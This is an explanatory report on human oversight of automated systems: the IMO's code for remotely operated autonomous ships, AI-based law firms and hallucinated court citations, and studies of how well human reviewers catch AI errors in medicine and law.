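Moving officers ashore saves much less if each still controls only one ship. Håvard Nordahl of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF says ships need to become independent enough for one crew to oversee several. In June 2026, a project called SEAMLESS demonstrated an autonomous voyage while remote operators watched, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* (2026). In the project's design, the shore crew normally sees only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and their screens switch to full information about that ship. If several ships have problems at once, another shore crew takes responsibility.

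This plan works only if another crew is free and has time to understand the situation. Ships on the same fjord meet the same fog, so they may well have problems at the same time. Experiments are needed to find out how many ships one person can handle and how quickly that person can take over.

A ship also needs a plan for losing all contact with the shore. Its designers define one or more fallback states, which are conditions the ship enters when it can't stay within its operating limits. In open water, it might slow down and hold its position. Doing this in a narrow channel could cause a collision, so the ship might have to continue to a wider stretch and anchor there. Crews normally release an anchor by hand, so builders will have to redesign the equipment to work remotely or automatically.

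If a crewless cargo ship loses its link to shore, its software must still avoid other vessels, such as trawlers. Nobody ashore can overrule the software until the link returns.

### The MASS Code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO)'s Maritime Safety Committee adopted the first worldwide rules for crewless and remotely controlled cargo ships in May 2026. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) applies to cargo ships covered by the main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) puts the minimum size at 500 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume. The Code excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft. It applies to each autonomous or remote function separately, so it can cover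 a fully crewed ship if the ship's country of registration (its flag state) finds existing rules insufficient.

SOLAS mainly covers international voyages. The Norwegian and Japanese ships sail domestic routes, so their own governments decide which rules apply to them and may choose to use the Code.

Part of the Code is goal-based, meaning that it specifies a result and leaves the method to the designer. The goal of the navigation chapter, for example, is safe navigation. One requirement is that people can override the navigation system from any place that can control the ship. The expected performance is an override that is simple, takes effect immediately and doesn't depend on the system it overrides.

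This approach lets the IMO write rules before the technology has settled, but it leaves much for flag states to decide. The general standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", with no accident rate or minimum detection distance, so two governments could reasonably accept quite different evidence that a ship meets it.

The risk assessment must consider single failures as well as events that could affect several systems at once. Designers should eliminate hazards where they can and add independent safeguards against the rest, with more safeguards where the risk is greater. They may use simulation, but not in place of full-scale tests. When an owner changes how a ship operates, the affected part of the assessment has to be repeated. The Code gives the example of a remote operations centre that is approved for one ship and then takes on a second.

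A remote operations centre needs a certificate for every ship it operates. Each ship's flag state is responsible for this certification, according to *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the Norwegian ship certifier DNV. Two places must never be able to control a ship at the same time, and both the centre and the ship must clearly show which has control. The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator and leaves that limit to staffing documents, which flag states approve.

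Remote operators must meet at least the qualification standards of the international convention on seafarers' training and have further training in remote operation. Governments may count work ashore as sea service when an officer renews a certificate, so some officers could lose touch with seagoing practice. Governments may also treat a remote operations centre as an extension of the ship's bridge. During the negotiations, one delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of these centres to decide this, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*.

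The Code requires the people in charge to be able to understand the system's outputs, check its decisions where appropriate, and override it. They should "always be able and prepared" to take over. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) argues from the draft text that this requirement seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous system as one that acts without human intervention. The two are compatible if software chooses the course without approval while an officer keeps the power to stop it. A harder problem is that an officer who must always be ready to take over one ship can't give full attention to two others, so a strict reading of the rule would remove much of the saving that Nordahl describes.

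### The master ashore

Under the Code, every ship has a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, even when working from an office. The software can't use a voyage plan until the master has approved it. The master must also receive the ship's alerts and have the means to intervene. Command may pass between several people during a voyage, but only one can be master at a time, and each needs enough time to learn the ship's situation before taking responsibility.

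If anyone is on board, the master must be there too. Taken literally, this rule would require the master to be on board when an empty ship rescues someone from the water. The chapter on search and rescue appears to allow the master to stay ashore in that case, because it requires a way for rescued people to talk to the remote operations centre.

A master ashore could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the software if, for example, it holds its course towards the trawler and alerts the master with two minutes left. The Code offers some protection by requiring that operators have "ample time" to take over, and that the ship keep records for at least 30 days in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. Investigators could use those records to check how much time the master had.

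The Code also requires companies that develop or operate the software to be accountable for it, but doesn't settle who pays for a collision. According to IMO records, one government wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, possibly including liability without proof of fault for the more autonomous ships. The adopted preamble doesn't mention liability.

### From voluntary to binding rules

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not binding. IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee kept 2030 as its target for adoption but accepted that it might have to reconsider.

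Before then, governments and companies are supposed to report how the voluntary Code works in practice, in what the IMO calls an experience-building phase. The committee ran out of time in May to design this phase, including what data to collect and how to store them, so it left the work to its next session. That session is scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026).

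These decisions will determine whether the binding rules are based on good evidence. A form that covers only accidents would miss most of the useful information the trials could provide, such as how often crews had to correct the software. The evidence may also arrive too late because, as DNV points out, the IMO can adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase is complete.

### Human error and the accidents crews prevent

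The safety case for removing crews begins with the share of accidents that involve human error. Anita Rothblum of the US Coast Guard's research centre estimated that human error causes, at least in part, about 75% to 96% of marine casualties, a figure often repeated in the industry. Preventing such accidents is one of MEGURI 2040's aims. Software doesn't fall asleep on watch or become absorbed in one screen, as officers sometimes do.

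But accident figures leave out the engine faults, small fires and mistakes on other ships that a crew dealt with in time. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 such problems a year. Its crews solve 998 of them, the other two end in accidents, and the crews' own mistakes cause eight more. Human error then accounts for 80% of the ten accidents. Removing the crews prevents those eight, but if the automated ships solve only 985 of the 1,000 problems, there will be 15 accidents a year. The automated ships would have to solve more than 990 to be safer. The real numbers are hard to find because crews may never report the problems they solve.

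Rothblum's qualifier "at least in part" is also important. Programmers, maintenance staff and remote operators make mistakes too, and one faulty software update could affect a whole fleet on the same day.

A ship with nobody aboard puts no crew in danger, but it also has nobody to fight a fire. The Code requires separate means of detecting and confirming a fire, and extinguishing systems that people can control remotely. If those fail, help has to come from outside the ship.

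The trials in Norway and Japan could supply some of the missing numbers. Their crews could log each fault they repair and each time they overrule the software. Investigators could then judge which of these would have led to an accident on a crewless ship.

### Seafarers' jobs

Seafarers' unions generally accept automation that helps crews but oppose using it to replace them. In a 2018 survey of maritime workers by the Nautilus Federation, a group of these unions, about 85% of respondents thought crewless, remotely controlled ships would threaten safety at sea, and nearly as many considered automation a threat to jobs. Union members have an interest in keeping crews on ships, but they also know about problems that never appear in accident reports.

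Ship Technology reported that Kongsberg's plans met similar resistance over safety, regulation and job losses. An-Magritt Ryste, a director at Kongsberg, blamed delays mainly on a "conservative" industry.

Supporters of crewless ships reply that there aren't enough officers. Krogness cites a 2021 industry forecast of a shortage of around 89,000 officers by 2026. Work ashore could also attract people who want to live with their families, or who can't work on a ship because they use a wheelchair.

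However, the new jobs may be far from the people who lose the old ones. At the IMO in May, the Cook Islands asked how the organisation would ensure a fair transition for seafarers, particularly those from developing countries. Each ship will probably also provide fewer jobs, since the savings depend on one crew overseeing several ships. In a trial that Kongsberg announced in 2024, one chief engineer ashore took on work for three ships.

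## Legal services delivered by software

Prior review is easier to arrange in legal work than at sea, and Garfield.Law uses it. LawFairy, the other technology-only firm the SRA has authorised, considers it unnecessary for its assessments.

### A debt claim from invoice to court

A plumber whose customer hasn't paid a £3,000 invoice can upload the invoice, and any contract, to Garfield. The software checks whether the time limit for suing has passed and searches company records to see whether the customer is solvent. It then offers to send a polite reminder or a letter before action, the formal warning that comes before a court claim. According to Legal Futures, the plumber reviews the facts in the letter before it goes out, and the letter makes clear that Garfield is an AI system.

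If the customer disputes the bill, the software assesses the reasons, prompts the plumber for any missing facts and drafts a reply. If the customer still doesn't pay, the software can issue a claim, request judgment when no defence arrives, or respond to a defence. For a trial, it assembles the documents and drafts a skeleton argument, a written outline of the case. The letter before action costs £7.50, and the claim form with its supporting particulars costs £50, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm*.

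Garfield combines a language model with an expert system, a program that applies fixed rules, here those of court procedure. Philip Young told Thomas that the expert system has overall control and that this greatly reduces hallucinations. The division is sensible because a filing deadline shouldn't depend on a model's prediction of the next word. But fixed rules can't ensure that the model interprets the customer's excuse correctly. The plumber can spot a wrong date or price, but a lawyer is more likely to notice that a letter accidentally concedes a point.

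The SRA's conditions for authorising the firm included client approval and the ban on proposing case law, the Law Society Gazette reported. The SRA also sought reassurance that Garfield had appropriate processes for quality checks. The firm therefore probably has more freedom to reduce the lawyer's check on model-written documents, a check Young already considers close to redundant.

### What the software did in the Wandsworth case

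In June 2026 Garfield announced its first trial win. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human-resources consultant, had claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business, which hired solicitors and brought a counterclaim. According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), Garfield's software generated the letter before claim, prepared and issued the claim, and responded to the defence and counterclaim. It also helped with a questionnaire about how the case should proceed, drafted four witness statements and prepared the trial bundle.

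Garfield then hired a barrister, Dominic Li, who argued the case at a three-hour hearing on 14 May. The court awarded the full £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) puts Taquidir's fees to Garfield at about £400, which may not include Li's fee.

Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) reported that no lawyer handled the work before trial. That is hard to reconcile with Young's statement in April that a lawyer checks every document the language model helps to create. Perhaps a lawyer read the drafts but wrote none of them. If that lawyer corrected the witness statements, the result was partly the lawyer's work.

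The case depended on whether the two sides had made an oral agreement, and on what terms. A lawyer reading a draft statement can't know whether a conversation happened as described, so only the witness could check the account of it. If a model adds a plausible detail and the witness signs without noticing, the mistake may come out under cross-examination, when it does the most damage.

One win is weak evidence of quality, because a good claim can succeed despite mediocre paperwork. Garfield has also said that clients have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved more than £500,000, or roughly £830 a claim. Calculating a success rate would require the number of claims that failed or that clients abandoned. Still, for many of these clients, the fair comparison is with writing off the debt. In the Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026),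 Young said that AI "did not replace the judge, the barrister or the legal system" but helped the claimant get a hearing.

### Immigration rules written as code

LawFairy uses decision pathways, not a language model, to reach legal conclusions. Its founder, Raj Panasar, a former corporate lawyer who learned to code, built the pathways from British immigration rules. Each step tests a condition, such as whether the applicant has a sponsor, and the answer determines the next step. The same facts always produce the same result, and a lawyer can trace how the software reached it. The Law Society Gazette called this an apparent return to the expert systems of an older generation of AI.

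LawFairy (2026) charges clients £149 for a report on whether they qualify under an immigration or nationality route, then offers to refer them to a solicitor at another firm for a separate fee. It covered more than 55 routes when it went live in April and more than 70 by November.

In Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, Panasar said that thousands of tests, some by immigration lawyers, had shown that LawFairy's system gives correct answers, and that it therefore doesn't need ongoing supervision. A client may receive a legal conclusion that no person has checked, which makes LawFairy more autonomous than Garfield, although its technology is older and simpler.

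Some cases require a person's judgement. Sebastian Jenks, LawFairy's head of commercial, told Thomas that the software organises the evidence and flags a case for human input if it depends on the applicant's credibility, a claim for protection, or whether a decision interferes too much with private or family life. Software can identify many of these cases from the type of application. Sönke Lund worries about cases that look routine but involve an exception or a discretion that the rules leave out.

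LawFairy's first completed consumer case offers a little evidence. Rose (2026) reported in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* that a Swiss client called "Tony" learned that an immigration adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. The software identified the right route. The same day, LawFairy put Tony in touch with a solicitor, Jasmine Ashley-Tagoe, who found further unresolved issues and saw the corrected application approved in September.

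The human adviser made a mistake that encoded rules are good at preventing. But someone still had to deal with the remaining issues, and it is unclear whether the software had missed them. Ashley-Tagoe praised it for flagging points that need professional judgement, so it may have identified some of them. The company chose to publicise this case. A client who had stopped at the £149 report wouldn't have had a solicitor's help.

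Missed exceptions may be hard to count. If LawFairy wrongly tells people they qualify, they'll probably find out when the government refuses their applications, after they've lost money and time. But people wrongly told they don't qualify may give up without anyone learning of the mistake, so complaints would miss many of the errors Lund describes. LawFairy could look for these errors by running its software on old cases that applicants won through an exception or an official's discretion, and counting how many it flagged.

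If the code has a gap, every client in the same position gets the same wrong answer until someone finds it and Panasar corrects the code for later clients. The same happens when a court ruling changes the law and nobody has yet updated the pathways. LawFairy also uses generative AI in its interface, so if the AI misinterprets a client's account of their job, the software could apply its rules correctly to the wrong facts.

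### Arbitration with a machine-written draft

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept a private decision instead of a court's. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers such cases, launched an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. The name is misleading because a human arbitrator decides every case, and the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the tool as "not an autonomous agent".

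Both parties must agree to use the AAA's arbitration software. They submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities, and correct the software's summaries. The software then analyses the main issues, and the arbitrator comments on the analysis. The software drafts an award, the arbitration equivalent of a judgment, which the arbitrator revises and issues. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that the AAA trained the model on more than 1,500 annotated construction awards. The software also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster, which is odd because that arbitrator will review the software's work.

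The AAA's early results show cases finishing 20–25% faster and costing at least 35% less. These figures don't measure whether the awards are right. The parties never see the draft award or the analysis of the main issues, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed. The AAA could test how much the draft influences the arbitrator by having a second arbitrator decide some of the same cases without the draft and comparing the awards.

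A losing party has few ways to reopen an award. In *LaPaglia v. Valve Corp.*, which involved a human arbitrator, the claimant alleged that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without deciding how much use of AI is too much, according to Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration*. A Canadian decision, however, set aside an award for overreliance on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*.

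The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced plans to extend the tool to other industries and larger claims, and eventually to disputes with more than two parties. Disputes that depend on whom to believe will be harder to add if there is still no hearing. The Wandsworth claim, though small, would have been poorly suited to a decision on documents alone.

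### Research, contracts and measured accuracy

Large law firms are also spending heavily on AI. Kirkland & Ellis has set aside $500 million to build its own tools, according to Legal Cheek. Some legal software now works as an agent, a program that carries out several steps in a row. A research agent might find relevant cases, read them and write a memo, while a contract agent might compare each clause with the client's usual terms and propose new wording. If a lawyer approves the memo or wording before anyone relies on it, the oversight is still prior review.

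New firms are building their whole service around such software. Conclusive Legal, which launched in England on 24 November 2026, uses AI to draft documents for court cases. It also reviews legal documents, with prices starting at £295 for up to ten pages. Its founder, Jessica Fitzgerald, says a solicitor checks everything before it leaves the firm. She compares the AI to a junior lawyer "doing the grunt work". Junior lawyers have usually learned from that work. Alecto, which handles property sales, has raised £15 million and wants to become Britain's leading provider of property legal services in 2027, according to *AI-native conveyancing firm raises £15m in seed funding* (Rose, 2026).

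Regulators elsewhere have not gone as far as the SRA. Thomas reports that reforms in Utah and Arizona allow new kinds of legal provider, including technology-enabled ones, and that some Canadian provinces have regulatory sandboxes.

Fitzgerald told Legal Futures (*AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval*, 2026) that Conclusive's software found 151 of 152 issues planted in a document, or 99.3%. Planting issues is a good method because the tester knows the right answers in advance. But the firm ran the test itself, on one document, and the score doesn't show how many sound passages the software wrongly flagged. The score also gives every issue equal weight, though missing one deadline could harm a client more than missing a dozen badly worded clauses.

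Fitzgerald also says there is "no room" for hallucinations, because the system is allowed to use only trusted legal sources. Research tools sold to lawyers have worked in a similar way for years. The software searches a legal database, and the model writes an answer from the results. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a Stanford study in which such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. That study tested products from 2024, so its rates aren't a guide to current ones.

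In *United States v. Farris* in April 2026, a lawyer whose filing contained errors admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which also owns the legal research service Westlaw. The appeals court warned that the risk of errors remains even when a trusted provider sells the tool.

### Invented cases in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI hallucinations. *AI Hallucination Cases* mostly covers decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The list had 1,455 cases in mid-May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company. American cases involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, with 361 so far in 2026.

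These numbers can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. Some of the increase may come from judges and opponents checking more carefully. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the American cases, and lawyers for 587.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3,609 AI hallucinations. About 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% misdescribed real cases, and 20% were false quotations. A program that only checked whether each cited case exists would catch about half of these errors. To find the rest, someone has to compare the filing with the judgments it cites.

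The best-known American ruling is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Two lawyers filed a document citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the false cases.

Penalties have since become much heavier in some cases. In February 2026 a New York federal judge, Katherine Failla, entered judgment against a defendant in the *Flycatcher* trademark case because the defendant's lawyer kept filing false citations. In one brief, 14 of the 60 cited cases didn't exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reported that in October Failla ordered the lawyer personally to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Most penalties are far smaller. Vaquill AI calculated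 a median payment of $3,000 among the American lawyer cases where one was recorded, and only 116 of the 587 lawyer cases list a professional sanction.

In England, the High Court's 2025 decision in *Ayinde* led to a solicitor and a barrister being referred to their regulators. The court held that a referral will probably be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court. The problem extends to large firms. In *Cork v Smith* (2026), Pinsent Masons misled the High Court by relying on AI search results, then reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. The authority received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the New Law Journal.

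### A duty that lawyers already had

Lawyers had a duty to check their work before these cases arose. American federal courts required them to read the cases they cite and confirm that they support the argument. In England, the solicitors' code of conduct barred solicitors from misleading the court and required them to supervise the work of others. Failla noted that the *Flycatcher* lawyer would have broken the rules just by citing cases without reading them, whatever software he had used.

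The lawyer used AI to draft the brief and said he had put it through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself.

Checking also uses up much of the time that the software saves. A model can draft a brief that cites 60 cases in minutes, but reading the relevant parts of those cases takes ten hours at ten minutes each. Some lawyers probably skipped this reading before language models existed, but citations copied from textbooks usually referred to real cases, so the shortcut rarely produced anything as conspicuous as an invented judgment. Even lawyers who do read a draft can miss errors in it, and experiments on reviewers help explain why.

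Garfield is not allowed to propose case law, which avoids this risk without relying on anyone to be careful. The restriction suits small debt claims, which often depend on invoices, contracts and witnesses. It would be a serious handicap in a case about a disputed point of law, and Young himself expects people with larger claims to want human lawyers.

### Who answers for a legal error

In its warning notice *Misuse of AI* (August 2026), the SRA told English solicitors that they remain accountable for work they prepare with AI, because AI has no legal personality. Supervisors may also have broken the rules if a junior colleague's false citations reach a court without adequate review.

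American courts have taken some account of how much control each lawyer had. In November 2026, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. The decision offers lawyers some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for errors they had little control over, though it still includes a misconduct finding against the local lawyer.

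Lund's question about redress is harder to answer for LawFairy, because it's possible that no lawyer exercised judgement on the client's case. The firm is still subject to the SRA's rules and must have insurance. A complaint would probably focus on whether the code applied the law correctly, and the software's record of its reasoning could make that easier to establish than what a solicitor was thinking. But the record won't include an exception that nobody encoded, so the client would first need to learn of it from someone else.

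Accountability also doesn't undo the harm. The *Flycatcher* defendant lost the case because of its lawyer's filings, and would have to bring another claim to recover anything from that lawyer. People who rely on a general chatbot to argue their own case are worse off, since they have no regulated firm to complain about and no professional insurance to claim on. For them, a supervised service like Garfield could be safer, even if its lawyers miss some of the software's mistakes.

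## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A reviewer can correct a machine's mistakes but can also spoil work that was right. Suppose the machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *r* of those errors and spoils a share *f* of the correct outputs. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* · *r* > (1 − *e*) · *f*

Suppose a machine gets 10% of 1,000 outputs wrong and a reviewer corrects half of the 100 errors. Review does net harm if the reviewer also spoils more than 50 of the 900 correct outputs, or about 5.6%. If the machine errs only 1% of the time, the same reviewer corrects five outputs and must spoil fewer than five of the 990 correct ones, or about 0.5%, for review to reduce the total number of errors.

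The table gives the largest share of correct outputs that a reviewer can spoil before review does more harm than good.

| Machine's error rate | Reviewer corrects 30% of errors | Reviewer corrects 50% | Reviewer corrects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

As the machine improves, its reviewers have to get better at leaving correct work unchanged. Philip Young suspects that the person checking Garfield's drafts adds more risk than benefit. If the drafts are good enough, he could therefore be right even when that person is a careful lawyer.

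The formula is valid only if overturning a wrong output yields the right one. That is true of a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram, but a doctor who rejects one wrong diagnosis may replace it with another. The formula also gives all errors equal weight, though missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman. Reviewers can often ask for more information, as Utah's doctors did with 9% of the renewals the chatbot recommended. This delays a sound renewal but doesn't deny it.

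### Errors planted by researchers

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of automation bias among physicians in Pakistan. A team in Lahore recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use their normal reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

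*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the physicians who received the planted errors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 8 to 20. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

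So training didn't make these physicians immune, and researchers have since tested warning cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The trial was small and used fictitious cases, and because every physician could consult ChatGPT, it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. In one group, half the cases contained errors, far more than a hospital would tolerate in a product. Frequent errors might make physicians more alert, in which case they would be more likely to miss rare ones.

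The Lahore physicians were making their own diagnoses with advice. A simulation in which 20 primary care doctors checked AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages is a closer match to prior review. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Medical Economics reported that all but one doctor sent at least one message containing an error. The doctors therefore corrected roughly 25% to 35% of the errors, close to the rate of the least effective reviewer in the table, yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

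Few studies also measure how often reviewers object to correct work. *EduPanel* (2026) does so for a language-model system that grades videos of teaching. Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct judgments. If they had overturned every judgment they disagreed with, review would have helped only where the system was wrong in more than about 18.5% of cases. In practice, they changed only 21% of their own ratings on items with planted errors, so a reviewer may notice an error and still not act on it.

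Experienced reviewers catch more of the machine's mistakes than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

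Reviewers sometimes agree with a wrong output because they would have made the same mistake on their own, not because of automation bias. The 2026 study *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* used errors the AI made by itself. Doctors who saw the wrong advice reached the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% for doctors who hadn't seen it, a difference that could be due to chance. If the lower figure is typical of difficult cases, even a reviewer unaffected by the machine would miss about four in ten of its errors.

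### When the machine does better alone

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians up to six difficult cases based on real patients and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%. Many of the physicians didn't know how to use the model well, since 14 of the 50 had tried such a model once at most.

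*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases but changed how physicians and software worked together. The 70 physicians pasted the whole case into a customised GPT-4, which made its own assessment and could then compare it with the physician's and point out disagreements. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they answered first and then saw its opinion, and 75% without AI. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly different from either combination. Contrary to the earlier finding, access to a model helped physicians, but there was no sign that they improved on the model.

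*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on many tasks, published between 2020 and 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two groups in standard deviations. On average, combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

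In one experiment from that collection, the AI was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, and people and the AI together reached only 69%. On the birds, people alone were 81% accurate, and together they reached 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine.

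Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, but newer ones give a similar result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents for the searching and data extraction. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task.

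People can also make mistakes when they overrule a machine. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study of ear images, clinicians rejected the software's diagnosis in 104 of the 499 cases where it differed from theirs. Their final diagnosis was right in 33 of those 104. The software still helped them overall. After seeing its advice, they corrected 384 of their own errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

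Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist, and three co-authors took this argument furthest in a JAMA essay in August. They argued that once AI is consistently better than doctors, having doctors correct it will probably make care worse, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). One of the four runs an AI health company, and another has invested in it and in OpenAI. The four acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases.

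The averages support them only in part. In most of these experiments, a person made the decision with advice from the AI, rather than approving or stopping a finished output. The person also usually had only the information given to the AI, whereas a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient. An average score can also hide a rare disaster. A hospital might reasonably accept a few more minor mistakes from its reviewers if those reviewers also stopped one fatal dose.

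### Breast scans and second opinions

Evidence from British breast screening is much closer to ordinary practice, because two people normally read each scan and a further review, called arbitration, settles disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took old scans from 45,602 women, replaced the second reader with Google's software, and had 22 readers work in pairs to arbitrate.

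The software flagged 3,124 women without cancer for recall, and pairs of reviewers correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them. The reviewers also wrongly overruled it for 93 women who did have cancer. In 80 of these 93 cases, the original screening had also missed the cancer, and doctors found it only later, between screenings or at the next one.

Human review did very well by number of errors, because the reviewers prevented about 25 unnecessary recalls for each correct recall they overturned. But they did net harm if delaying a cancer diagnosis is more than 25 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. This comparison somewhat overstates the harm, because the software had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's position, and a recall might not have found those cancers.

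Review also removed most of the software's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the first reader and the software together flagged 34% of the cancers that doctors had found only at the next screening. After arbitration, 8.1% were still flagged, compared with 5.5% for two human readers. Overall, this process was no worse than ordinary double reading and took about 40% less reading time.

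de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested a different order with real patients in Aberdeen. Two people read the scans of 10,889 women without seeing the software's opinion. The readers then looked again at 1,345 scans that the software had flagged and they had cleared. They recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, on top of the 106 that routine reading had found.

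Readers took 30 seconds or less for 63% of the second reviews. They found three of the 11 cancers in those quick reviews, so a short check isn't necessarily careless. But the women have not yet had three years of follow-up, so nobody knows how many of the 1,290 dismissed flags were correct.

### What makes review work

In Aberdeen the software couldn't influence the first reading, because people had already recorded their decision. But MASAI's radiologists saw the software's marks as they read and still detected more cancers, so an independent first reading isn't essential. It does ensure that a person has looked at the case without being influenced by the software.

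Other evidence on the best order is mixed. Everett's physicians did no better overall when they answered before seeing the AI's opinion, and did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. The transcripts also suggested that the AI had already received the physician's answer and followed it in its supposedly independent assessment. For a real second opinion, neither party can see the other's answer. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes Liu and colleagues' pooled analysis of 52 clinical studies, in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence.

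Reviewers also need time, and courts often have very little. When a person sued for a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check whether the papers meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimate that staff attorneys in Los Angeles spend four minutes on each case, with about 55 pages of files per case. The court granted all 92 requests in one sample, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over.

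In one study, 66 law students had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist of the requirements. Half also used software that recommended whether each requirement was met and quoted the passages it relied on. These students were 6% more accurate and 26% faster than those without it. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of the software's mistakes.

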